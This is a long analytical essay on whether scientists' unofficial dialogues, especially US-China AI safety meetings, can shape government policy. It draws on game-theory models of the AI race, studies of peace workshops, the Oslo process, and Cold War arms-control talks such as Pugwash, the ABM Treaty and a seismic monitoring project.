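A philosophy teacher's 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, takes the opposite side, and its model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a country values winning the race with a controllable AI at W, a catastrophe at −C, and nobody building superintelligence at 0. Let d be the probability that whoever builds it causes a catastrophe. Building it alone is then worth (1 − d)W − dC, which is negative when d is greater than W / (W + C). The race is an assurance game when d is above that threshold and a prisoner's dilemma when d is below it. The threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine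 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

The post's author argues that several heads of AI companies should accept that an agreement is feasible, given their own views. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, for example, have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. But presidents and ministers make treaties, so their estimates matter most. A commenter doubted that leaders would see the harm of a catastrophe as so much greater than the benefit of winning, since a leader might hope that superintelligence would prevent ageing and death. The author replied that most government decision-makers are not taking life extension into account.

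Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think the idea of a race comes mainly from Americans, and that China may feel compelled to join one if the idea takes hold. The Trump administration has declared that it wants "global AI dominance", but it has also repeatedly loosened controls on exports of advanced chips. To Rendall and colleagues, this suggests that the administration has not consistently tried to race.

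If they are right, mistrust may be the main obstacle in Beijing, while Washington may simply want to win. The scientists would then have difficulty influencing either government, because American signatures do little to reduce Chinese mistrust, and reassurance from any signatory does not stop a government from wanting to win.

### Experts who teach governments their interests

A government may want to win because it underestimates the danger. In that case it needs to learn more about the technology, and experts may be able to teach it. The standard theory of how they do so comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue about epistemic communities. He defined these as networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. The members can come from different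 disciplines, but they share:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of problems to which they apply their skills for the sake of human welfare.

Scientists who sign a statement on AI safety share some values and a policy enterprise, but it is less clear that they share detailed beliefs about causes. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about the likelihood of a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and about whether people would detect the problem in time.

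Haas described the process in terms of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. Officials face a problem they do not understand, and often admit this only after a crisis. They turn to experts, who explain how the problem works. The experts may tell them directly where the country's interests lie, or point out the aspects of the problem from which officials can work this out. One government may then influence others. If the experts also gain positions in ministries and international bodies, their view becomes part of the routine and can survive a change in the balance of power. The other articles in the issue applied the theory to cases including nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer.

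According to Haas, governments consult such experts to learn how a physical or social process works and what is likely to follow from a policy, not for guesses about other countries' intentions. AI scientists are much better suited to this role than to vouching for their governments. The role also weakens the cheap-talk objection, because a minister can ask advisers to check a technical argument without trusting the people who made it.

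Persuasion and reassurance may both be necessary. Suppose experts convince the two governments that superintelligence is more dangerous than they had thought, and the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3. The governments are now in an assurance game, but each will still race unless it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will not. Each therefore needs to know that the other has also been convinced, which a joint statement could help to show. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

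But experts often fail to persuade leaders. Haas acknowledged that leaders expect to stay in control when they delegate to experts, and that some political scientists think leaders accept only advice that serves their existing aims. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided, leaders tend to decide on political grounds. One study in the issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, suggested that experts could agree only on subjects that were not politically controversial, and AI is now very controversial.

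Experts don't need to agree on everything, though. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that the American arms-control community consisted of several factions with some common ground.

The theory also needs more testing. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept had developed little since 1992, and that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists, in single case studies. Such studies can show how experts influenced a particular policy, but they provide little evidence of how often experts try and fail.

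A short meeting and a signed text are also limited ways to gain this kind of influence, which in Haas's account comes largely from years of work inside institutions. A statement may be most useful for getting officials' attention. Haas noted that experts whose findings reach the news can themselves cause the shock that makes governments seek advice.

Attention could also encourage a government to race. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is usually also an argument that AI will be extremely powerful. Guest and colleagues wrote that they and people they knew had repeatedly seen listeners respond to warnings about AI by becoming keener for their own group to develop it faster. If ministers react the same way, a warning intended to lower the payoff for racing alone could raise it instead.

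## Studies of workshops: changed participants and effects on negotiations

Kelman thought control groups were too difficult to arrange for his own workshops, but a few researchers have used them in similar programmes to test whether meeting the other side changes the people who attend. To study whether any change then affects official negotiations, researchers have mostly interviewed organisers and compared peace processes.

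### Effects on the people who attend

The best-known controlled study comes from Sri Lanka, then in the middle of a long ethnic conflict. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) compared people who had attended a four-day peace workshop with two groups who had not. A year later, the participants showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group than either comparison group did, and donated more money to help that ethnic group's poor children.

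The donations matter because people can easily express empathy to please a researcher, whereas giving money costs them something. The delay matters too, because Rouhana feared that participants would unlearn what a workshop had taught them once they went home, and here at least some of the effect lasted a year. But a gift to poor children is politically safe, since the giver does not have to defend the other side's demands in front of angry neighbours, which is the difficult part of returning home.

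A comparison group is useful only if its members were similar to the participants before the workshop. People willing to spend four days with the other side may already be unusually sympathetic, and might have given more money anyway. Random assignment deals with this problem best, because attendance then depends on chance.

Psychologists have studied contact between groups far more than peace workshops. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, pooled 515 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, but contact accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice (the square of the correlation). Many of the studies were surveys, which cannot easily show whether contact reduced prejudice or whether less prejudiced people sought out contact.

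Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, therefore kept only the 27 studies that had assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who had contact ended up less prejudiced than about 65 per cent of those who did not. The effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, the kind closest to Kelman's conflicts. None of the studies tested whether contact reduces racial or ethnic prejudice in people over 25, and track-two participants are nearly always older.

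A randomised experiment in Sri Lanka was less encouraging than Malhotra and Liyanage's study. Researchers writing for USIP tested a reconciliation programme at the University of Colombo and concluded that it might have only a limited effect on attitudes connected with the risk of atrocities. They noted that the programme was short and that there was a risk of selection bias. (Random assignment does not remove that bias if, for example, people who dislike the programme drop out.) They also found it hard to write survey questions that measured these attitudes accurately, and were unsure how far findings from one case would apply elsewhere.

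Vice ministers are very different from students. Officials usually have firmer opinions, and staff who will supply reasons to keep them. The change that matters is also different, because the contact studies mostly measured feelings, and an American official can accept that Chinese scientists really do fear losing control of AI without feeling any warmth towards them. This belief about a fact might be easier to change than a prejudice, since evidence can bear on it directly, but the contact studies provide no estimate of this.

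Workshops also vary greatly in what happens at them. Rouhana surveyed the published descriptions and found that facilitators worked at three levels. Some helped participants with their own feelings, such as past wounds and the difficulty of forgiving. Others dealt with stereotypes and misunderstandings between the individuals present. A third group, which included Rouhana and Kelman, concentrated on the political conflict between the two societies and treated better personal relations only as a means of addressing it. A study showing that the first or second kind of programme increases empathy is weak evidence for Kelman's method, and even weaker evidence for a meeting where computer scientists draft a statement.

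### Kelman's workshops and the Oslo agreement

On 13 September 1993, Israel and the PLO signed the Declaration of Principles, the first of the Oslo accords. Kelman had been working towards such a breakthrough for two decades. In *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough*, Kelman (1995) argued that his workshops had helped in three ways. They had given some Israelis and Palestinians practice in talking productively to the other side, so experienced people were available when negotiations began. They had produced information and ideas that negotiators could use. And they had helped create a political atmosphere in which both societies were open to a new relationship.

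The claim about people is the easiest to check, because it concerns names and jobs. When official talks opened in 1991, several Palestinians from the continuing workshop that Kelman and Rouhana had started in 1990 joined the negotiating teams. Some of its Israeli members took up posts under Yitzhak Rabin, who became prime minister in 1992, so people from both sides could carry ideas from the workshop into official work.

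But those official talks stalled after moving to Washington, and the agreement came from a different channel. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, write that this channel began as unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and PLO affiliates under Norwegian sponsorship. Senior Israeli officials joined once the academics had shown that the PLO was willing to deal. The participants soon began drafting an agreement, which Kelman did not ask his participants to do. Carson (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, calls Oslo the most notable example of track one-and-a-half. Oslo is good evidence that an unofficial channel can become an official one, but weaker evidence about problem-solving workshops.

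The effects Kelman claims on ideas and atmosphere are harder to separate from the effects of other people's work. Çuhadar and Dayton mention an initiative by the American Psychiatric Association in the early and middle 1980s, and meetings sponsored by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences towards the end of the decade. If an idea about Palestinian self-government reached an Israeli minister, it could have come through any of these, or from a newspaper. Even if two decades of unofficial contact made Oslo easier, there is no way to tell how much one series of meetings contributed. The influence of a particular AI dialogue will be similarly hard to isolate, because there are about a dozen of them.

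Only the leaders could recognise the other side's standing, and they did so in an exchange of letters. On 9 September 1993, Yasser Arafat wrote to Rabin that the PLO recognised Israel's right to exist in peace and security. He also accepted the UN resolutions underlying the peace process and renounced terrorism. Rabin replied in one sentence that Israel had decided to recognise the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people and to begin negotiations with it.

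The exchange was unequal, since Arafat recognised a state and Rabin recognised an organisation. Its timing also fits poorly with Kelman's theory, in which acknowledgement comes first and makes compromise feel safe. The negotiators in Norway had already agreed on the text of the Declaration when the two leaders sent their letters, so formal recognition was partly something the parties bargained over. Private acknowledgement may well have come earlier and made the bargaining possible, as Kelman would have expected, but the letters resulted from that bargaining and are not evidence of what made it possible.

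### Other explanations for Oslo, and its breakdown

Both sides also had reasons to negotiate that were unrelated to the workshops. The PLO had supported Iraq in the crisis that led to the 1991 Gulf War, and the Gulf states cut off much of its funding. The PLO's main great-power supporter, the Soviet Union, had collapsed. Within the occupied territories, the Islamist movement Hamas was competing for the PLO's followers. On the Israeli side, a Palestinian uprising that began in 1987 had shown the burden of the occupation, and Rabin had campaigned on a promise to reach an agreement on Palestinian autonomy.

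The psychologist Dean Pruitt's readiness theory can account for the effects of both these pressures and the workshops. According to Pruitt (2015), parties enter negotiations when they are motivated to end the conflict and optimistic that talks can succeed. War, debt and domestic rivals provide the motivation. Unofficial contact could provide some of the optimism by showing each side that some people on the other side would make a deal. On this view, a workshop does little to sway leaders who see no need to negotiate, but it might persuade leaders who want to negotiate but think it hopeless.

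This division of labour is plausible and fits the assurance game, but it makes the workshops hard to test. If no talks follow, the organisers can say that motivation was lacking, unless someone measured it beforehand.

The peace process later broke down. An Israeli opponent of the accords assassinated Rabin in 1995, the Camp David summit failed in 2000, and a second uprising, or Intifada, followed. Çuhadar and Dayton found little agreement on the cause. Analysts have blamed half-hearted leaders, hard-line constituencies, the lack of any way to enforce the agreements, badly prepared negotiating teams, American mediation, poor timing, and the failure to address the conditions that sustained the conflict.

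Some critics put part of the blame on the unofficial method itself, charging that Oslo had relied too heavily on secret talks between elites and had neglected to win over ordinary Israelis and Palestinians. This would be the re-entry problem on the scale of a whole society, since the trust built among a few people had not spread to millions of others. Çuhadar and Dayton thought the charge needed more analysis, because grassroots projects were also widespread after 1993, although less common than elite ones.

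The breakdown does not refute Kelman's claim to have contributed to the breakthrough, since his work could have helped the two sides reach an agreement that later failed. But it is evidence against the stronger hope that once each nation accepted the other, both would believe that a compromise was meant to last. The two leaders had exchanged recognition in writing, yet within a decade neither public had much confidence in the other's intentions.

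### Comparisons between cases

One peace process can't show whether unofficial talks usually help, so Ronald Fisher, a psychologist who studies third-party intervention, compared nine cases in *Paving the Way* (2005). They ranged from Burton's meetings on Malaysia and Indonesia in the 1960s to the talks between Peru and Ecuador in the late 1990s. The others were the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Lebanon, Mozambique, South Africa, Tajikistan, Moldova, and Georgia and South Ossetia. Fisher asked the same questions about every case, a method political scientists call structured, focused comparison. He looked for ways the unofficial meetings had affected official peacemaking, and concluded that such meetings can make a significant, sometimes essential, contribution to it.

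South Africa offers a well-documented example of unofficial talks informing a government. Between 1987 and 1990, Afrikaner intellectuals met privately in England with leaders of the African National Congress (ANC), then a banned organisation. One of the Afrikaners, the philosopher Willie Esterhuyse, told the South African intelligence service what he had heard. The government therefore had a direct account of what the ANC wanted before it opened formal negotiations.

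According to Carson, the model of transfer that Fisher set out in the book's introduction has three routes from a workshop to groups with some input into policy. A participant who holds or has held office can reach the leadership directly. An academic or the head of a voluntary organisation is more likely to affect public and political opinion, which then puts pressure on leaders from outside. The model is useful for planning because an organiser who uses it has to identify which route the participants could take.

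*Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation*, a later article by Fisher (2007), compared five successful interventions in ethnic conflicts to test his theory that mediators should match their method to how far a conflict has escalated. For instance, unofficial workshops can address hostility and misperception, while powerful official mediators press for a settlement. The cases gave the theory some support, but the order of interventions varied too much for anyone to apply it strictly.

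Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, examined four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives, some on water and some on Jerusalem, and separated two kinds of effect. An initiative could affect the process of negotiation, for example by making negotiators better informed about the subject or about the people they were negotiating with. It could also affect the outcome, if something from the unofficial talks ended up in the negotiators' proposals or in an agreement.

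The initiatives were more successful at influencing the process of negotiations than the outcome. Çuhadar found one case in which an idea became part of the outcome. Three conditions were present, of which organisers control only the first: the organisers had carried out their transfer plan effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political willingness.

Çuhadar found mostly similarities between the initiatives on water and those on Jerusalem, even though the issues are very different. Water is partly a technical matter, and hydrologists from both sides can agree about how much an aquifer holds, whereas Jerusalem is sacred to both peoples. On both issues, the organisers relied mainly on influential participants, the effects were mainly on the process of negotiation, and success depended on the same conditions. With only four initiatives, the comparison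 is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that scientific subjects move into policy more easily. AI safety resembles water in that experts can establish a good deal together, but negotiators may still not listen to them.

Çuhadar also identified asymmetry as a barrier, since ideas and people from the unofficial talks reached one negotiating team more than the other. If one delegation has spent months with a joint proposal and the other is reading it for the first time, the second will naturally suspect that the proposal favours its opponents. Something similar could happen between the United States and China, because the Chinese scientists have closer ties to their government than the Western scientists have to theirs.

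### Talks that failed to influence negotiations

Fisher gathered successes, but organisers of unofficial talks during the wars in Yemen and Syria mostly failed to influence the official negotiations. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022) studied these talks for UN Women in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*. They interviewed 31 people and held workshops with 25 more, all of them participants, organisers or funders of the talks.

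The main obstacle was that the official processes had stalled. "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product," as one participant working on Syria said. Interviewees also found many of the unofficial talks superficial, funding was intermittent, and the organisers did not coordinate well enough to send officials a joint message. One workshop participant complained that track two had expanded to include people without sufficient connections to official negotiators. Participants, especially women, also risked persecution and attacks on social media when they returned home, a harsher re-entry than a scientist returning to Montreal from an AI safety dialogue would probably face.

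Paffenholz and Hashem asked for examples of success, but the ones they got generally lacked detail. People who named a specific case often said they doubted it had made much difference. None of the detailed examples involved a project that women had led or taken part in, or one that focused on gender equality, although women were better represented in the unofficial talks than in the official ones. The people who attend a dialogue are therefore not necessarily the people whose ideas reach the official talks.

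Paffenholz and Hashem warn that continuing to direct ideas at a stalled process may be futile. Carson found a milder version of this problem in two later projects, one on the Old City of Jerusalem and the other on an international security presence after a peace agreement. Both had recruited influential participants with close ties to officials, but there were hardly any official negotiations in which their ideas could be used, so she could not say how well transfer had worked. Likewise, during the two-year gap in official American-Chinese talks on AI safety, a scientists' proposal could reach individual ministries, but there was no joint negotiation where officials could discuss it.

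Statistics on a large number of conflicts make it possible to compare places with and without unofficial mediators, which a few cases cannot do. *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first statistical study to compare official and unofficial tracks of diplomacy. Böhmelt found that official mediation tended to be the most effective, because official mediators have more leverage and resources. Official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone.

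Mediators do not choose conflicts at random. Mediation will look more effective than it is if they prefer easy conflicts, and less effective if they are called in only when everything else has failed. Böhmelt used a statistical model that first estimates which conflicts attract mediation and then corrects the estimate of success. The correction is only as good as the researcher's account of how conflicts come to be mediated. He also studied mediation in general, including by NGOs that try to broker a deal, so his results apply only loosely to workshops where nobody bargains. Still, his results, like Çuhadar's work and the experience in Yemen and Syria, suggest that unofficial talks depend on an official process to do much good.

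### Why the evaluations may be too favourable

Much of the evidence comes from people who ran the meetings, because confidential meetings leave few other witnesses. Kelman wrote the chapter on his own workshops in Fisher's book, and Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, wrote the one on the Tajikistan dialogue, which he had helped to lead. But an organiser who has spent twenty years on a project will remember officials who showed interest better than those who did not. Rouhana warned that both habits of thought and motivation incline practitioners to overestimate their influence. He wanted them to state the expected results in advance, which would stop them from simply picking out a good one afterwards.

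Choosing cases for success is a more serious problem. *Paving the Way* set out to gather the strongest available evidence of successful transfer. Suppose there were 90 conflicts with unofficial talks and 90 without, and nine in each group ended in agreement. The talks would have made no difference. An editor could still fill a book with the nine agreements that followed unofficial talks, and every chapter might accurately describe ideas moving from the workshop to the negotiators, but the book would leave out the other 171 conflicts.

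Such a book can show that transfer happens and by what routes, but not how often it happens or whether the parties would have agreed anyway. The cases also count as successes because they contributed to official peacemaking, which did not always bring peace. Georgia and Russia, for example, fought a war over South Ossetia in 2008, three years after the book came out.

The state of official negotiations may also affect which unofficial projects take place. Çuhadar and Dayton listed 79 unofficial Israeli-Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and sorted them by aim. Some tried to produce proposals that official negotiators could adopt, some tried to improve relationships, and a few did both. Between Oslo and the second Intifada, 28 projects worked on proposals and 14 on relationships. After the Intifada began, only nine worked on proposals, but the number working on relationships was still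 14.

Organisers appear to have drafted proposals when there were negotiators to read them, and concentrated on relationships when there were not. Promising negotiations may therefore have prompted the drafting, so a correlation between unofficial drafting and official progress does not show that the drafting caused the progress. Similarly, if dialogues on AI between Chinese and Western scientists multiply just as the two governments begin talking, both may be responses to the same alarming new systems.

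Çuhadar and Dayton also interviewed 19 practitioners and found that they shared a set of beliefs, not yet validated, about when ideas pass from unofficial talks into politics. The practitioners did little strategic planning for how to get their ideas to officials. Many relied on choosing influential participants, but Carson reports from the same research that this was not enough, and that organisers and participants had to take further action.

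Participants are another source of evidence, and they are less committed to a project than its founder. *Tracking for peace*, by De Vries and Maoz, examines the experiences of Israeli Jews who took part in talks with Palestinians, and describes the obstacles that kept the talks from having a significant political influence. But participants usually see only their own part of the process. A professor who hands a paper to a minister's adviser rarely learns whether the minister read it, so participants may underestimate or overestimate their influence.

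Organisers could address some of these problems. An organiser with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lot, then compare those who attended with those who did not. Before a meeting on AI, for example, the organiser could ask junior officials who applied how likely the other government would be to honour a limit on dangerous systems, then ask both groups again a year later. This would test the effect of contact on people and beliefs that the existing experiments leave out, though it would not show that a minister changed policy. An organiser could also deposit a dated list of proposals with an outsider, who would later look for them in official documents and in the proposals of negotiators who had never heard of the meeting.

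### How the two kinds of evidence fit together

Both the experiments and the case comparisons show that participants can gain from these meetings, but the gains they report differ. Malhotra and Liyanage measured empathy, and most research on contact measures prejudice. In the accounts of negotiations, the useful gains were mostly knowledge and experience: what the other side could accept, who on that side could deliver it, and how to talk to them. Esterhuyse needed to tell South African intelligence officers accurately what the African National Congress wanted, but he did not need to make them fond of it.

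A survey showing warmer attitudes after an AI dialogue would therefore be a poor guide to the dialogue's influence.

None of these studies both follows people close to power and compares them with a control group, so even together they do not establish that workshops change policy. Workshops could change participants, and the account of Oslo could be accurate, even if the average effect on negotiations is very small, because most of the people who change may never be in a position to influence a decision.

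The case evidence makes it likely that unofficial talks sometimes improve negotiations that governments already want, mainly by preparing the negotiators. There is much less reason to think that they get unwilling governments to negotiate, or that their proposals often end up in an agreement. Çuhadar found one such instance in four initiatives on a conflict that had attracted perhaps more unofficial diplomacy than any other.

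## Scientists' talks on arms control: the historical record

The AI scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 cited the Cold War as a precedent. American scientists began discussing nuclear weapons with Soviet colleagues in 1957 and with Chinese colleagues in 1988, and governments later signed treaties that included some of what the scientists had discussed. Minutes, diaries and Communist Party resolutions that have since come to light show parts of the path from a meeting to a government's decision, which researchers who study workshops have rarely been able to trace.

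### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957, when the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both blocs and from non-aligned countries to meet in Pugwash, a Canadian village. At the time, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to talk about security. Smaller groups grew out of the conferences, including a Soviet-American study group on disarmament, whose American chairman was Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist.

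In the early 1960s, some of the Americans began to worry about anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, separates their argument into two parts. The first is that ABMs feed the arms race. If one side can intercept some missiles, the other side's cheapest response is to build more, so both end up with larger arsenals and are no safer. The second is that when both sides have ABMs, each has more reason to strike first in a crisis, because a first strike destroys many enemy missiles on the ground and leaves the attacker's defences facing only a weakened retaliation.

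Soviet scientists at first opposed a ban on defences. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalled hearing the American engineer Jack Ruina argue for one in 1964. The Soviet side did not even think the idea worth analysing. It assumed that nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive weapons, and memories of the Second World War made the proposal impossible to justify to the Soviet public. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, also rejected the American argument when the US defence secretary put it to him at a summit in June 1967.

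Millionshchikov told this story at a study group meeting in Moscow in December 1967, according to the American minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. By then the Soviet scientists had changed their position, and the agenda they proposed included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin". But they were still far from convinced. One of them, Aleksandr Shchukin, compared a thin defence to a cobweb because it would not stop a real attack. Millionshchikov thought it too early to take the Americans' questions to his government, because a leader would examine him like a student and he would not know the answers.

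Official talks began in 1969. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, which they reduced to one in 1974. A companion agreement covered offensive missiles. With the treaty, the idea of limiting missile defences reached the level of commitment, eight years after the Soviet scientists had dismissed it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

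The timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced governments if their influence began in 1964. The December 1967 meeting came too late to have been the origin, since the US government was already willing to hold official talks on the subject. Politicians also rarely conclude on their own that defending their cities is dangerous, which is some evidence that the idea came from the scientists.

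The people who took ideas from the talks to their governments are better documented on the American side. Henry Kissinger attended the December 1967 meeting and became President Nixon's national security adviser just over a year later. Doty and other scientists advised him informally while he was negotiating the treaty, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019), a history based partly on participants' diaries. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, helped persuade the Soviet government. Rani found that scientists like them had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but there is very little record of what they told him.

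Participants' later accounts of their influence should be read with care. In September 1972, a draft report to the Soviet Academy listed the ABM Treaty among six agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found the report in Millionshchikov's papers and quotes it in lecture slides (Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). Yet less than five years earlier, another Soviet participant, Aleksandr Vinogradov, had complained in Moscow that governments had not implemented a single Pugwash proposal. Much may have changed in five years, but Pugwash's Soviet participants answered to the Academy, so the report may also have overstated what Pugwash had achieved.

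In 1988, the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky credited Doty's group with teaching the Soviets that offence and defence were connected. In the 1967 minutes, though, the Soviet participants insist on the connection and welcome the Americans' new willingness to discuss both together. At least some of the influence on this point seems to have gone from the Soviets to the Americans.

### Adler's strategists and the sceptics

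Emanuel Adler, who applied Haas's theory of epistemic communities to the treaty, argued that American strategists and scientists had done the decisive work earlier. In his account, they developed the theory of arms control among themselves, their government then adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union only afterwards. Some of this work took place in a seminar that Harvard and MIT ran around 1960. Its members included Kissinger, Doty, the game theorist Thomas Schelling and Jerome Wiesner, who soon became President Kennedy's science adviser.

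Doty told his hosts in Moscow that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, which fits Adler's account. The Soviet scientists were therefore hearing views close to American policy from people who could discuss them freely. If AI follows the same pattern, scientists may need to persuade their own governments before a joint meeting can achieve much.

Sceptics doubt that the scientists' ideas mattered so much, because both governments had other reasons to sign. The arms race was expensive, especially for the Soviet Union. Evangelista, who thinks the scientists were influential, also lists cost and parity as factors. Once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, it could accept limits without making its inferiority permanent. Nixon's officials valued the treaty as a way to check the Soviet nuclear threat, according to the National Security Archive's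 *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

Cost and parity explain why the two governments wanted some agreement around 1970, but they explain less well why it restricted defences so tightly. Rani suggests that Soviet leaders may have accepted the limits for a reason unrelated to the theory of stability. If they had concluded that missile defence didn't work, they lost almost nothing by giving it up and gained a diplomatic success. They would also have heard the stability argument from American negotiators, even if no scientist had mentioned it. Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' arguments were crucial and that the leaders would have agreed without them.

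That judgment seems fair, although the two possibilities overlap. The Americans had argued in 1964 that defences would be destabilising and would also fail against a determined opponent. If Soviet leaders lost faith in the technology, scientists who had been to Pugwash may have been part of the reason. But Soviet engineers could also have discovered the problem from their own tests.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

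A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections the United States wanted for underground tests. In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused.

Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, was close to Gorbachev and had accompanied him to London in 1984. In October 1985, he told von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already proposing monitoring stations in both countries. In May 1986, the Soviet Academy and the NRDC signed an agreement in Moscow. This account comes from *An appreciation* (von Hippel,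 Cochran and colleagues, 2025), an obituary of Velikhov by people who had worked with him.

The Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* reports that the agreement allowed American scientists to set up three stations within 125 miles of the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists to set up three at a similar distance from the American site in Nevada. Seismometers that close can detect very small explosions, so the project would demonstrate that a ban on underground tests was enforceable.

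According to von Hippel and colleagues, some members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, strongly opposed the plan. But the party leadership approved it on 9 July 1986. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) instructs the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the government supports "the agreement reached between the Soviet and American scientists", and puts Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) reported in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that an American team established the first station, also on 9 July.

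Of the three episodes, this one has the best evidence that scientists' talks influenced a government. The official decision came about six weeks after the scientists' agreement and explicitly refers to it. The person who took the agreement to the government is known by name, and the Soviet government changed its conduct by letting foreigners monitor one of its most secret sites.

It is still unclear who had the idea first. Gorbachev may already have decided to accept monitors when Velikhov made his offer in October 1985, in which case the agreement with the NRDC carried out a policy instead of causing one. The opposition in the Politburo suggests that the matter was not settled. Even so, Gorbachev had a strong motive of his own, which was to embarrass Washington into joining his moratorium. The resolution ordered the party's propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview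 in Pravda and a television report. One American seismologist told the Los Angeles Times that he suspected the Soviets of having reasons "other than just scientific", but thought the experiments would be valuable anyway.

The project also influenced the American Congress. On 8 August 1986, Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram on the floor of the House, which voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet moratorium continued. The administration did not change its position. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium later that month, a State Department spokesman repeated that joining it was not in American interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. In December the Soviet leadership decided to resume testing, noting in a secret resolution that the United States had carried out 23 tests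 during the moratorium (Wilson Center archive, 1986).

Congress did not order an end to American testing until 1992, and negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Von Hippel and colleagues trace both to the seismic project. The project may well have helped by removing the objection that nobody could verify a ban, but the Cold War had ended by then, which must have made a ban much easier to accept.

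### The American and Chinese weapons scientists

The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980 to talk to Soviet scientists. Panofsky, who chaired it, wanted a similar dialogue with China, which had not yet joined any agreement limiting its nuclear weapons. He was already advising the Chinese government on a particle collider. In May 1988 he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

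According to Wang, Zhu Guangya, the technical head of the Chinese weapons programme, stayed away from the meeting. Panofsky's friend T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate who had known Zhu since the 1940s, arranged a lunch for the three of them. Zhu promised to do his best, and obtained permission from the Central Military Commission, which controls China's armed forces. At the first formal meeting that October, the Chinese participants reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express.

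The talks lapsed after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989 and resumed in California in 1991, with Zhu leading the Chinese delegation. By then he had set up the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control as a counterpart to the American committee. The group's later sponsor was nominally non-governmental, but all the group's members worked for the government. The Americans were independent, but the State Department briefed them before their first formal visit, and they kept it informed.

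Both sides kept the discussions private and issued no joint statements. Panofsky thought people would be franker if nobody was trying to influence public opinion. The dialogue therefore differed greatly from IDAIS, whose signed statements are meant for people who did not take part. The Chinese scientists had little need for a public statement because their chairman was already a senior official.

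In 2008, after twenty years of talks, the two groups published a glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese. Such a glossary is useful because officials cannot negotiate a limit if they mean different things by it. Guest and colleagues recommend glossaries for AI safety too, partly because writing one gives experts from both countries a reason to work together. A good first entry would be 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

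Participants have made larger claims. Richard Garwin, the committee's longest-serving member, counted China's signing of the test-ban treaty in 1996 among the dialogue's achievements. The timing fits, since China signed eight years after the talks began, and Zhu was ideally placed to pass on ideas from them. But governments and activists had been calling for a test ban for decades, so the idea was not specific to the dialogue.

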